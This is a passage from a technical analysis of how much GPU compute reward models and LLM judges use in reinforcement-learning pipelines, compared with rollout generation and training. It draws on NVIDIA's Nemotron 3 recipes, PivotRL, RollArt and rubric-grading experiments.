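The multiple-of-16 rule may account for part of this jump. Training and generation take 60 nodes, so the number of Gym nodes can only be 4, 20, 36 and so on. An operator who needs slightly more than four has to reserve 20 or take nodes from another role, as NVIDIA did for the reasoning teacher. The RLHF teacher's grading could therefore need anywhere from 5 to 20 nodes, a ratio of 0.18 to 0.71. The rule could also explain why the instruction-following teacher has 20 Gym nodes in both versions, since the GenRM already fills four and adding any other judge requires 20.

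Neither version records what NVIDIA actually ran. NVIDIA presents the earlier guide as a reference for the mechanics, and it covers one round of distillation (the stage in which the student learns from the teachers) with a handful of teachers. For the released model, NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers and ran two rounds. NVIDIA also describes jobs on more than 3,000 GPUs, while the largest stage in the recipe uses 1,024. The recipes show how NVIDIA's engineers thought GPUs should be divided among the roles, but the fivefold difference between the two versions suggests that such a division can be only loosely related to the work each role does.

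### Teachers as graders

The distillation stage has another kind of grader. The student writes the rollouts, and a teacher reads each one and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same tokens. The advantage of a token is then:

advantage = log(probability under the teacher) − log(probability under the student)

A token gets a positive advantage when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Each task has one assigned teacher, so only one teacher processes each rollout. Like a scalar reward model, the teacher processes the text once and generates none of its own, but it scores every token.

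NVIDIA's default for this stage is 224 nodes: 64 for training, 128 for generation, 12 for Gym and 20 for five teachers (four each). The teachers have 9% of the nodes, or 0.16 nodes for each generation node. The launch command also loads the three judges on the Gym nodes, even though the teachers supply the training signal. Counting the Gym nodes as grading too raises the share to 14% and the ratio to 0.25.

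Each teacher is the same size as the student, so the ratio of 0.16 is about half the one third assumed in the worked examples above. That ratio would match the actual work if writing a token took about six times as much GPU time as reading one, which is plausible because rollouts in this stage can reach 192,000 tokens. But each teacher gets four nodes however many rollouts it reads, so any match may be a coincidence.

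### Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super is smaller than Ultra, with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, according to its technical report, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The GenRM and the general judge are larger than the policy. Both are versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 1.8 times as many active parameters as Super. The safety judge is the same small model that Ultra uses.

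NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* gives the node counts for the main stage, and NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* gives those for the final stage. Both sets of counts are based on nodes with eight B200 GPUs each. The recipes don't list training nodes separately, but subtracting the generation and Gym nodes from the total leaves 32 for training in each stage.

| Stage | Total | Generation | Gym | Remainder | Gym share | Gym-to-generation ratio |
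|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 109 | 72 | 5 | 32 | 4.6% | 0.07 |
| RLHF | 72 | 32 | 8 | 32 | 11% | 0.25 |

As with Ultra, the RLHF stage reserves a larger share of nodes for judges than RLVR does. The RLHF configuration has eight copies of the GenRM for eight Gym nodes, which suggests one copy per node and little room for anything else. Both ratios are lower than Ultra's in the later guide, although Super's judges are larger relative to the policy. Either Super's judges did less work per rollout, or the nodes were not allocated by amount of work. Like the Ultra guides, these recipes do not document what NVIDIA ran in production. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, an overview of the same pipeline, warns that they use only the open part of the training data.

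A later guide, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, lists higher totals, up from 109 to 183 nodes for RLVR and from 72 to 100 for RLHF. The guide doesn't divide these totals by role, and its setup uses H100 GPUs instead of the faster B200s, so the extra nodes could have gone to judges, generation or training.

The totals do set limits on the judges' part. If judges gained nothing, they have 5 of 183 nodes in RLVR and 8 of 100 in RLHF. If they gained every extra node, they have 79 and 36:

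| Stage | Extra nodes | Judges' share if they gained none | Judges' share if they gained all |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 74 | 3% | 43% |
| RLHF | 28 | 8% | 36% |

The upper limits assume that training and generation did not shrink, which is reasonable given that the new GPUs are slower.

Judges seem to account for a good part of the increase, because the stages that grew are the ones with judges. The two software-engineering stages stay at 64 nodes in both versions, despite the change of GPU. Under the later guide, users request extra Gym nodes for the stages with judge models, but the commands for software engineering don't include any.

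The upper limits still look too high. They would require 16 times as many judge nodes for RLVR and 4.5 times as many for RLHF. An H100 has less than half the memory of a B200, so each copy of a large judge needs more GPUs, but that would only double or triple the number of judge nodes. Any larger increase would mean NVIDIA also ran many more copies of its judges.

### How many comparisons a group needs

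Both models learn from groups of 16 rollouts per prompt, and the GenRM judges responses in pairs. The number of calls therefore depends on which pairs it compares. For a group of *n* rollouts, comparing every pair takes

calls = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

which is 120 calls for 16 rollouts, or 7.5 for each rollout. The number grows with the square of the group size. For 100 answers it is nearly 5,000, as *IRPM*, a paper on reward models, points out.

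A scheme that uses less compute arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one only with the next. The GenRM compares response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, and finally 16 with 1. This takes 16 calls, one for each rollout.

Each response in the circle appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, which helps to offset any preference the judge has for one position. In each comparison, the GenRM gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. The ranking breaks ties between the helpfulness scores. A response's reward, before any adjustment for length, is the average of its two scores. Comparing every pair would average 15 scores per response and probably make the reward less noisy, but it would take 7.5 times as many calls.

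NVIDIA used the circle for Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in the family, because comparing every pair would have taken too much compute. It took a similar approach for Super, whose GenRM can also judge responses against written principles. Ultra's GenRM has the same pairwise format, so NVIDIA probably used the circle there too.

Each RLHF step for Super or for Ultra's RLHF teacher has 128 prompts, so the schemes differ by thousands of calls:

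| Calls | Circle | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Per group of 16 | 16 | 120 |
| Per step of 128 groups | 2,048 | 15,360 |
| Per GenRM copy, Super (8 copies) | 256 | 1,920 |
| Per GenRM copy, Ultra in the earlier guide (4 copies) | 512 | 3,840 |

The choice also affects how long a step waits for its rewards, because a comparison can't start until both responses exist. When the last rollout of a group finishes, two comparisons remain if the GenRM compares responses in a circle, and 15 remain if it compares every pair.

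*IRPM* proposes using comparison data to train a judge that scores each response on its own. This also takes 16 calls for a group of 16, but each call reads one response instead of two.

### Do the node counts fit the circle?

Ultra's node counts allow a rough check, because they limit how much the GenRM can write in each call. Suppose rollouts average 10,000 tokens, and the GenRM reads only the final answers, as it did for Nano, at 1,000 tokens each. Suppose also that writing a token takes three times as much GPU time as reading one, and that the Gym and generation nodes are equally busy. If reading one token takes one unit of GPU time, generating a rollout takes 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 units. With 20 Gym nodes for 28 generation nodes, the GenRM has 30,000 × 20/28 ≈ 21,400 units for each rollout. In the circle, it makes one call per rollout. Reading the two answers takes 2,000 units, which leaves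 enough time to write about 6,500 tokens.

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Gym nodes for the RLHF teacher | Tokens written per call, circle | Tokens written per call, every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (earlier guide) | 760 | Not enough time to read the answers |
| 20 (later guide) | 6,500 | 290 |

A judge that reasons before it scores can easily write several hundred or several thousand tokens, so comparing rollouts in a circle is feasible in both versions of the recipe. Comparing every pair would be impossible with four nodes, and with 20 it would limit the judge to a short paragraph per call. Longer rollouts would relax these limits. At 30,000 tokens per rollout, 20 nodes would allow about 2,200 tokens per call even if the judge compared every pair, though four nodes would still be too few.

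The GenRM's output also gets longer when a prompt comes with several principles, because NVIDIA's GenRM scores and ranks the two responses on each principle before it gives an overall judgment. Only the overall scores count towards the reward. Adding principles makes each call longer but doesn't add calls. In the calculation above, the GenRM reads both responses in the time it takes to write about 670 tokens, so a few extra paragraphs of assessment can take longer than reading the responses.

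## PivotRL: as many GPUs for grading as for rollouts

NVIDIA's recipes for Nemotron 3 assign judges at most 0.71 nodes for each generation node. Zhao and colleagues assign as many GPUs to grading as to rollouts whenever the two run on separate hardware. These configurations are baselines for their system, PivotRL, which moves GPUs between rollouts, grading and training during a step. The grader is a GenRM in all their experiments.

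### Four even splits

Zhao and colleagues trained four policies on math problems with up to 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs. The reward was the sum of a rule-based check and the GenRM's score. Prompts could be up to about 2,000 tokens long, rollouts 15,000 and the GenRM's responses 20,000. The disaggregated baselines divide the GPUs as follows:

| Policy | GenRM | Rollout GPUs | Grading GPUs | Training GPUs | Grading's share |
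|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GLM-Z1-9B | 8 | 8 | 16 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 12 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 16 | 32 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 32 | 32 | 64 | 25% |

These are shares of allocated GPU-hours. The 7B policy's run has a higher grading share only because training gets a quarter of the GPUs instead of half.

### Why the split might be even

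The GenRMs range from six times the policy's size to less than a tenth of it, counting active parameters (about 3 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 billion for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B). If GPU time per token scales with active parameters, and writing a token takes three times as much of it as reading one, then:

grading-to-rollout ratio = (GenRM size / policy size) × (*R* + 3*G*) / 3*R*

Here *R* is the length of the rollout and *G* the length of the GenRM's response. Zhao and colleagues give the limits on both but not the averages, which could be far lower. In *RollPacker*, three quarters of the responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, despite a limit of 16,000. The next table therefore shows the ratio both at the limits and for a 1,000-token rollout with 10,000 tokens of grading.

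| Policy and GenRM | GenRM size / policy size | Ratio, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens | Ratio of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 9B | 6 | 10 | 62 | 1 |
| 7B and 30B-A3B | 0.43 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 32B and 30B-A3B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 72B and 122B-A10B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 1 |

An even split is reasonable for some of these pairs at some lengths, but no single combination of rollout and reasoning lengths makes it right for all four. Cutting the GenRM's reasoning from 20,000 tokens to 2,000 would reduce the GPU time for grading a 15,000-token rollout by 72%.

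Active parameters are also an imperfect guide to GPU time. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a study of training with rubric graders, replaced a dense 32B grader with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about a tenth as many active parameters. Grading time fell only from 60 to 18 seconds per step, a factor of 3.3. (The trained policy also scored lower on a medical benchmark, 48.9 instead of 56.4.) Judging by grading time, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about as much GPU time as a dense 10B model, which would roughly triple the calculated ratios for the 7B and 32B policies.

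The formula that Zhao and colleagues use to predict decoding speed suggests why. The time to write one more token of every text in a batch is:

time = *A* × tokens in the KV cache + max(*B*, *C* × number of texts) + *D*

*B* is the time to load the model's weights, *C* × number of texts is the time for the arithmetic, and *D* is a fixed overhead. Having few active parameters reduces the arithmetic for each text, but it reduces the loading time much less, because different texts use different parts of a mixture-of-experts model and a large batch needs most of them.

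The *A* term also makes grading slower than in the simple calculation. At the length limits, the policy's text grows from 2,000 to 17,000 tokens, and the GenRM starts with those 17,000 and grows the text to 37,000. On average, the GenRM reads nearly three times as many cached tokens for each new one as the policy does.

The number of GPUs that one copy of a model occupies also constrains the split. In the largest configuration, each copy of either model takes eight GPUs, so the nearest alternatives to 32 and 32 are 24 and 40, and the ratio can be 0.6, 1 or 1.67 but nothing in between. But rounding can't explain the equal split in the smallest configuration, where the GenRM is six times as large as the policy. Each copy there takes one GPU, so Zhao and colleagues could have divided the 16 GPUs in 15 ways.

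Zhao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline for the highest throughput, but they don't list the splits they tried or explain why an even split between rollouts and grading was best. The share of GPUs used for training varies from 25% to 50%. They may have searched for the best number of training GPUs and divided the rest equally, which seems more likely than four separate searches all producing an exactly even split.

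### Moving GPUs during a step

PivotRL keeps copies of both models in the cluster's CPU memory, so any GPU can load either one. A GPU that changes roles discards its old weights and KV cache. It saves to CPU memory whatever the old role will need again, such as the optimizer state that training builds up over many steps. Unfinished texts return to a queue, and another copy of the same model reprocesses them and continues where they stopped. Rollout and grading GPUs change roles one model copy at a time, whereas training GPUs all change together.

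A planner decides when to move GPUs. If a full batch of graded rollouts is ready, training gets them. Otherwise, the planner divides the number of unfinished texts in rollouts and in grading by each role's current throughput, and adds GPUs to the role with the larger result. It then compares possible moves by their expected gain in tokens:

benefit = 60 seconds × (throughput after − throughput before) − tokens lost during the move

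In an example from the paper, three possible moves have benefits of 3,774, 4,183 and −3,359 tokens, so the planner chooses the one worth 4,183. If no move has a positive benefit, the GPUs stay where they are. The 60 seconds is an assumption about how long the gain will last. The planner moves GPUs too rarely if this window is much shorter and too often if it is much longer.

The moves are quick. Loading a model for rollouts or grading takes from about one second for the 1.5B policy to nine seconds for the 122B GenRM, and restarting training takes up to 8.5 seconds.

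Zhao and colleagues show how this works for the 7B policy on 32 GPUs. All the GPUs start on rollouts, because there is almost nothing to grade yet. As rollouts finish, the planner moves more and more GPUs to the GenRM. Eight GPUs switch to training when a batch is ready, then return to rollouts. As the next step's prompts come in, GPUs gradually move from grading back to rollouts too. The disaggregated baseline keeps 12 GPUs on grading throughout.

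### What moving GPUs gained

PivotRL processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as colocated deployment and 1.50 to 1.95 times as many as disaggregated deployment, with the same total number of GPUs. It also processed 1.66 to 1.97 times as many as a hybrid in which rollouts and grading take turns on one group of GPUs and training runs on another. In a longer comparison, PivotRL reached the same reward and the same score on a math benchmark in about 30 hours, while the colocated and disaggregated runs each needed more than 50. The learning curves are nearly the same when plotted by training step, so PivotRL learned about as much per step as the other two.

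Much of the gain came from using idle training GPUs. Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler strategy that moves only these GPUs and always divides them evenly between rollouts and grading. In two configurations, it achieved 1.55 and 1.27 times the throughput of disaggregated deployment, compared with 1.95 and 1.61 for PivotRL. The even division gave about half of PivotRL's gain. Throughput was lower, at 1.31 and 1.05 times, under a rule that moved GPUs according to how full each role's KV cache was.

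### Reserved GPUs as evidence of demand

If PivotRL can do the same work 1.50 to 1.95 times as fast on the same GPUs, at least 33% to 49% of the GPU-hours allocated to the disaggregated baselines were avoidable. These include time when GPUs were idle or had too little work to run efficiently. Even a well-tuned fixed allocation can therefore use far more GPU-hours than a pipeline needs.

For the 7B policy, Zhao and colleagues broke down the waste by role, measuring how long each ran below 20% of its peak throughput. In the disaggregated baseline, rollouts still spent a lot of time below that level and the training GPUs were often idle, but grading spent much less time below it than under colocation. Grading therefore probably made up a larger share of the GPU-hours used in that run than the 37.5% it was allocated.

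In other pipelines, the number of reserved GPUs overstates the work of grading. *RollPacker* gives the example of systems reserving 25% of all GPUs for a judge, the same share as in three of the four baselines here. When it measured a GPU reserved for a 7B judge, only about 22.6% of the processing units were active on average, with a peak near 80% during rollouts. *RollArt* (2025) avoids such reservations by running its reward model as a shared service.

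*DecomposeRL* (2026) shows the opposite error in a run that used one H100 for grading and another for everything else. It trains a 7B policy to check factual claims, with a 32B LLM judge as the grader. The run took 120 hours, or 240 GPU-hours. A second run replaced the judge with eight small classifiers, totaling about 3.2 billion parameters, that output a label without writing any reasoning. This run took 48 hours on a single H100, including grading.

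Rollouts and training therefore need at most 48 hours on one GPU. In the original run, the GPU running them must have been idle for at least 72 of the 120 hours, presumably waiting for the judge. Grading therefore accounted for 60% or more of the GPU-hours used, although it had only 50% of those allocated. Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours, but only once. With the smaller grader, the policy's accuracy was 0.5 points lower on familiar kinds of data and 0.6 and 1.5 points lower on two unfamiliar benchmarks.

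### A grader 48 times the size of the policy

The most lopsided pairing of grader and policy is in *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training system Tencent built for its messaging service WeChat. In one test, a 72B GenRM grades a 1.5B policy on school-level math problems. The baseline reserves 24 GPUs for the GenRM and uses 8 for both rollouts and training, so grading gets 75% of the allocated GPU-hours. Wu and colleagues identify grading as the main bottleneck.

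They also ran the same models colocated on all 32 GPUs. Average training time fell by 20%, but grading took slightly longer on 32 GPUs than on 24, because moving the huge GenRM in and out of GPU memory took more time than the eight extra GPUs saved. The problems were short and the batches small, so there was little grading work to spread that overhead across.

Wu and colleagues chart the time for each stage without stating the figures in the text, but the 20% saving gives a rough upper limit on grading's share of the time. Grading got no faster, so the whole saving came from the other stages. These went from 8 GPUs to 32, which should make them at most about four times as fast. To save 20% of the total, they must have taken at least 27% of the baseline's time, leaving at most 73% for grading. If grading took between half and 73% of the time, and the stages ran one after another, it accounted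 for 75% to 89% of used GPU-hours.

The baseline's GPU split is also a poor measure of how much compute grading needs. Wu and colleagues write that they allocated GPUs in proportion to model size, but a ratio of 72 to 1.5 would give the GenRM 31 of the 32 GPUs. In a second test, a 1.5B GenRM and a 3B policy get eight GPUs each, although the policy is twice as large. Each machine has eight GPUs, so they seem to have assigned whole machines in both tests rather than followed exact proportions.

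Training took 59% less time with colocation in this second test. Letting every stage use 16 GPUs instead of 8 would normally halve the time at best, so part of the improvement probably came from other differences between the two systems.

Wu and colleagues also examined what happens when the trainer rejects some rollouts after grading and generates replacements. Some training methods do this when every rollout for a prompt earns the same reward. If 40% are rejected, an average of 1.67 rollouts must be generated and graded for each one used in training. The grading-to-rollout ratio stays the same, but grading's share of the whole run increases because the trainer doesn't train on the rejected rollouts. In the worked example with a judge the size of the policy, the share would rise from 15% to 19%.

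Wu and colleagues search for a better split instead of using a rule. The combined time for rollouts and grading is long when either role has too few GPUs and has a single minimum in between, so the search can measure two splits, rule out the part of the range beyond the slower one, and repeat. With the 1.5B GenRM and the 3B policy, the resulting split was faster than one proportional to model size at every response length they tested. They repeat the search at intervals during training, because rollouts tend to get longer as the policy learns and the length of the GenRM's reasoning is hard to predict.

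## RollArt: a reward model with mostly idle GPUs

A small grader with its own GPUs may leave them mostly idle, unlike the GenRMs in PivotRL's baselines. Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built the training system that *RollArt* describes. In one test, they trained an 8B policy on software-engineering tasks, using 28 H800 GPUs for rollouts and 4 for a 7B reward model. The reward model's GPUs averaged 7.4% utilisation.

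### Allocated and used GPUs

Grading had 4 of the 32 GPUs, or 12.5% by allocation. Multiplying by utilisation gives an estimate of the GPUs used:

4 × 0.074 ≈ 0.3 GPUs, or about 1% of the 32

The grading-to-rollout ratio falls just as sharply when measured by GPU use instead of allocation. By allocation, it is 4/28, or 0.14. In a profile of the same task, generation took 54% of each step, so the 28 rollout GPUs were equivalent to about 15 fully occupied ones. Adjusting the grading GPUs for idle time as well gives a ratio of 0.02.

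The estimate of 1% is only indicative, because *RollArt* reports "GPU utilisation", which can mean two things. In Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, it means the percentage of time the GPU is running anything at all. By that definition, each reward GPU worked 7.4% of the time, and 1% is a fair estimate of grading's share of GPU-hours. *RollPacker*, from largely the same team, instead measures how many of the GPU's processing units are active. Many of those units are idle during decode, so a GPU could average 7.4% on this measure while working much more of the time.

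### A step that includes an environment

The step times favour the lower estimate. The profiling run in *RollArt* used 32 H800s and batches of 128 rollouts. Five steps without failures took 366 seconds on average:

| Stage | Time | Share of step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy generates text | 197 s | 53.8% |
| Training | 84 s | 23.1% |
| Environment start-up | 53 s | 14.6% |
| Actions in the environment, and grading | 31 s | 8.5% |

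If grading started only after the rollouts had finished, the reward GPUs worked for at most 8.5% of the step. Grading would then account for at most about 1.1% of the GPU-hours, whatever "utilisation" means. These limits don't hold if some grading overlapped with generation, because the overlapped work would not appear as a separate stage.

The environment is a software container in which the policy runs commands and edits code. Starting one means downloading its files and launching it. Each task then takes 30 to 50 turns, and the policy waits for a result after each. This work runs on CPUs and lengthens the step without adding to generation or grading, so both take a smaller share of the elapsed time. The effect is larger when an environment fails to start properly, which happens in about one step in ten in Alibaba's production runs. Steps with failures averaged 513 seconds, and start-up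 took 78% of their rollout time.

The GPUs stay reserved while the environments run, so the shares of allocated GPU-hours shrink too. Generation takes 70% of the combined generation and training time, close to the share allocated to rollouts in Olmo 3's 32B run.

Agentic tasks can even raise the grading-to-rollout ratio, because much of a rollout may be tool output that the policy reads but doesn't write. Suppose 20,000 of a rollout's 30,000 tokens are tool output, and the policy processes each of them once. If reading a token takes one unit of GPU time and writing one takes three, the rollout takes 50,000 units, with 20,000 for reading the tool output and 30,000 for writing the other 10,000 tokens. A judge of the same size that reads the whole rollout and writes 1,000 tokens takes 33,000 units, so the ratio is 0.66. It would be 0.37 if the policy wrote all 30,000 tokens.

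A hardware comparison in *RollArt* supports the idea that reading can dominate long interactions. For a game with 20 to 100 turns, two H800s finished the rollouts in as little as 53% of the time that six H20s took. The two sets of GPUs cost about the same, but the six H20s together have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth and less than half the arithmetic capacity of the two H800s. The H20s were faster for math problems with fewer than five turns, where the policy mostly writes.

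### Why reward GPUs wait

A grader is idle until the policy finishes a rollout, and then many requests arrive close together. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a run that trained a model to write CUDA code (programs for Nvidia GPUs). Rollouts and training were colocated, and each batch had 2,048 rollouts. For about half of each step, no grading requests arrived because the policy was either training or still generating its first rollouts. Requests then peaked at more than 180 in ten seconds and tailed off as the longest rollouts finished.

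A full step took over 600 seconds, so the average was below 34 requests per ten seconds, less than a fifth of the peak. If every request required the same amount of work, a grader with enough GPUs to handle the peak without a queue would use them less than 20% of the time.

Reserving fewer GPUs reduces idle time but can delay training. In the software-engineering run, each of the four reward GPUs worked for 27 seconds of a 366-second step, or 7.4% of the time. A single GPU would need 108 seconds to do the same grading. If all the grading came after the last rollout, switching to one GPU would lengthen the step by 81 seconds, or 22%, and free only 9% of the GPUs. Keeping mostly idle reward GPUs can therefore be reasonable if nothing else can share them.

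### Serverless grading

*RollArt* sends finished rollouts to a serverless platform, which starts copies of the reward model when requests arrive and releases the GPUs afterwards. This works because the reward model's weights stay fixed and it keeps no information between calls, so any copy can grade any rollout. The policy is harder to run this way because its weights change after every training step.

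RollArt tested serverless grading with three math jobs on a cluster of 16 H800s, using an 8B policy and a 7B reward model. Both configurations used eight GPUs for training. The local one used four of the others for rollouts and four for grading, while the serverless one used all eight for rollouts. With serverless grading, utilisation of the reward GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and the rollout phase, including grading, fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Sending a request to the serverless platform added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most.

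Doubling the rollout GPUs would normally cut rollout time roughly in half, so the released GPUs explain the whole gain. The comparison somewhat favours the serverless configuration, which also used GPUs outside the cluster, though probably only a few. If utilisation is proportional to work, the grading that four GPUs did at 6% utilisation would need about 0.27 of a GPU running at 88%, or around half a GPU if rollouts arrived twice as fast.

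Serverless grading also removes the grader from a run's GPU count. Alibaba used *RollArt* to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five generation GPUs for each training GPU. The reward workers ran on the serverless platform, so this ratio can't be used to estimate grading's share.

### Sharing GPUs with the policy or with other runs

*RollPacker* runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs at the same time. They can share each GPU through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) because neither model keeps all the processing units active. Memory is a tighter constraint, because the policy needs space for its KV cache. The system therefore keeps at least half of the judge's weights in CPU memory and copies layers to the GPU as the judge needs them.

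Sharing the GPUs with MPS made steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing them without it. Copying layers while the GPU was computing made grading up to 1.4 times as fast as doing one after the other, with the largest gain at 32,000 tokens. However, MPS doesn't guarantee isolation from errors, so a fault in the judge could disrupt the rollouts too.

The value of faster grading depends on how long rollouts take. *RollPacker* groups prompts with long responses into occasional separate steps, which shortens the other steps considerably. On a code task, this raised grading's share of elapsed time from 13% to nearly 22%, although the tests were no slower. On a mixture of math, code and judged questions, the grading improvements increased the total speedup from 1.30 to 2.01 times for a 7B policy with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. For a 32B policy with a limit of 32,000 tokens, they increased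 it only from 2.21 to 2.48 times. These gains include the effects of shorter time limits for code tests as well as GPU sharing.

*DistRS* is a reward service that several training runs share. Training usually waits for a whole batch of rewards, so only the request that would finish last has to start immediately, and the scheduler can queue the others as long as they finish before it. The scheduler uses arrival and running times from the previous batch to find the smallest number of workers that would avoid a significant delay. When several runs compete for workers, it first serves the batch with the earliest expected finish time.

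Zhu and colleagues used 3.79 times less GPU time for grading when six runs shared the service than when each run had its own GPUs, with enough of them to avoid any queue. The average delay was 0.62 seconds per step. The shared service can't have used less GPU time than the grading required, so the separate GPUs must have been working at most 26% of the time.

The saving may differ for an LLM judge. The grader here spends about 50 seconds compiling code on CPUs, then runs it for a few seconds on a GPU that it can't share during the test. A judge can process many rollouts together on one GPU. The six runs were replays of the same recorded run with staggered starting times, so real runs with different workloads might fit together better or worse.

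Grading without a model can also take a lot of hardware. Zhu and colleagues report that it can use thousands of CPUs and hundreds of GPUs in production. In the CUDA example, the GPU time per step grew during training because the policy learned to write code that compiled, so more of its rollouts reached the GPU test.

PivotRL moves GPUs between roles, so it doesn't need other runs to share them with. Judging parts of an unfinished rollout can also spread the work more evenly.

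### Slower training with a busier grader

Reserving GPUs for a grader can slow training even when the grader has more work to do. In *StageBreaker*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small video-generation models on six GPUs. The graders were vision-language GenRMs, which examine frames from each video. In one configuration, two GPUs ran the grader and the other four handled rollouts and training.

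In the run that Peng and colleagues analysed in detail, the reward GPUs were busy for 36% of each step, about five times the utilisation in the software-engineering run. Multiplying allocation by use gives a rough comparison:

| Run | Share of GPUs reserved for grading | Utilisation or busy time | Grading's part of all reserved GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RollArt*, software engineering | 12.5% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
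| *RollArt*, math | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, video | 33% | 36% | 12% |

Even so, training was 22% slower than with all three stages colocated on the six GPUs, so each step took about 28% longer. In tests with two training algorithms and two reward models, training with reserved GPUs ran at 0.71 to 0.78 times the speed of colocation.

The slowdown came from idle time in both groups. The two reward GPUs were idle for 64% of the step, and the other four waited for the last scores for 13% of it:

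(2 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.13) / 6 = 30%

Dividing the same work perfectly among six GPUs would therefore cut the step to 70% of its length. Colocation cut it to 78%, most of the possible gain, even though it required swapping models in and out. Grading took about 17% of busy GPU-hours, half its allocated share.

Reserving GPUs for grading is more attractive when colocated GPUs would sit idle waiting for a few long text rollouts. Video models generate each video in a fixed number of steps, so rollouts take nearly the same time and GPUs spend little time waiting. Generating several videos together also gives little speedup. With four GPUs instead of six, each GPU had to generate and train on six videos instead of four, and grading during the rollouts didn't save enough time to make up for the extra work.

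*StageBreaker* reduces the idle time by starting the weight update before the rewards arrive. In GRPO, the reward affects the update only through the advantage, which multiplies a quantity that the trainer can calculate from the rollout alone. A limit on the size of updates depends on the advantage's sign, so the trainer prepares a version for each sign and discards one when the reward arrives. Storing both takes little memory because the trainer changes only a small set of added weights.

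The reward GPUs also take over some of the video decoding and training. This raised their busy time from 36% to 84% of a step and made training 1.41 times as fast as with colocation and 1.81 times as fast as with GPUs reserved for grading. Much of the added busy time goes to work for the policy rather than grading. If scoring takes no longer than before, it fills at most 65% of the shorter step, and policy work fills the rest of the busy time.

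## Rubric graders: two experiments that measured judging cost

Most of the graders described so far make about one call per rollout. A rubric grader can make ten or more, because it judges the rollout on every criterion in a list. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much compute this takes and compared the policies trained with low-compute and high-compute graders.

### From criteria to a reward

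Each prompt has its own rubric. Scale AI describes rubrics of 7 to 20 items, which it sorts into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" criteria. Pitfalls are mistakes to avoid, and they often have negative weights. The judge returns 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, combine the verdicts on medical questions like this:

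reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

A response gets a reward of 1 if it meets every positive criterion and avoids every pitfall, but enough pitfalls can make the reward negative. Xie and colleagues rephrase each pitfall as something to avoid, so all the weights are positive and the reward stays between 0 and 1.

One of the science questions asks for the average time between collisions in a gas. Its rubric has seven criteria, including the right formula, consistent units and sensible rounding. A sample response met six of them but used the most probable velocity without converting it to the average velocity. GPT-4o gave it 0.773, so the criterion it failed carried about 23% of the weight.

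The criterion states the conversion factor, so the judge could catch this mistake without knowing any physics. That may be why small judges do fairly well with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which introduced this way of training on science and medical questions, found that rubrics helped smaller judges and reduced the differences between judges of different sizes. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reports that a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters provided a useful training signal when given criteria specific to each question.

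### One criterion per call, or several

A judge can take one criterion per call or several at once. Separate calls have to repeat the instructions, the prompt and the response each time. Suppose these take up 1,200 tokens and the rubric has 12 criteria of 50 tokens each:

| Criteria per call | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens read with perfect prefix caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15,000 | 1,800 |
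| 3 | 4 | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| 12 | 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Prefix caching could therefore remove most of the extra reading, but only if the shared text comes first in the prompt. Plesner and colleagues put the instructions and the conversation before the criteria for this reason. In the prompt for the 8B judge that Xie and colleagues used, the criterion comes before the response, so the judge has to reread the response in every call, even with caching.

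Other pipelines also put several criteria in each call. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) allows up to four, only for efficiency. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) grades the whole rubric in one call per rollout, but judge calls still take up most of the elapsed time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), rubric training used more compute per step than any other baseline because the judge had to check every rollout against every criterion in a stored collection.

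Batching can make the rewards less informative. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies with both methods, and batching gave the higher average score in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Batching also produced more tied rewards in seven of eight settings, and in all eight it produced more groups in which every rollout had the same reward. Such groups provide no training signal in GRPO, so their wasted rollouts offset part of the saving.

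A strong judge's verdicts may change less when it grades several criteria per call with little reasoning. Plesner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same responses twice, once with one criterion per call and moderate reasoning, and once with three per call and little reasoning. The verdicts matched on 95.5% of criteria. In a separate test, three leading models from different companies agreed with one another on 84% to 91% of criteria.

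Skipping some criteria also saves calls. Shahriari, Som and Song (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, predict how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, then judge only the most informative half. Average scores across four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of those from judging every criterion.

### A probe in place of written verdicts

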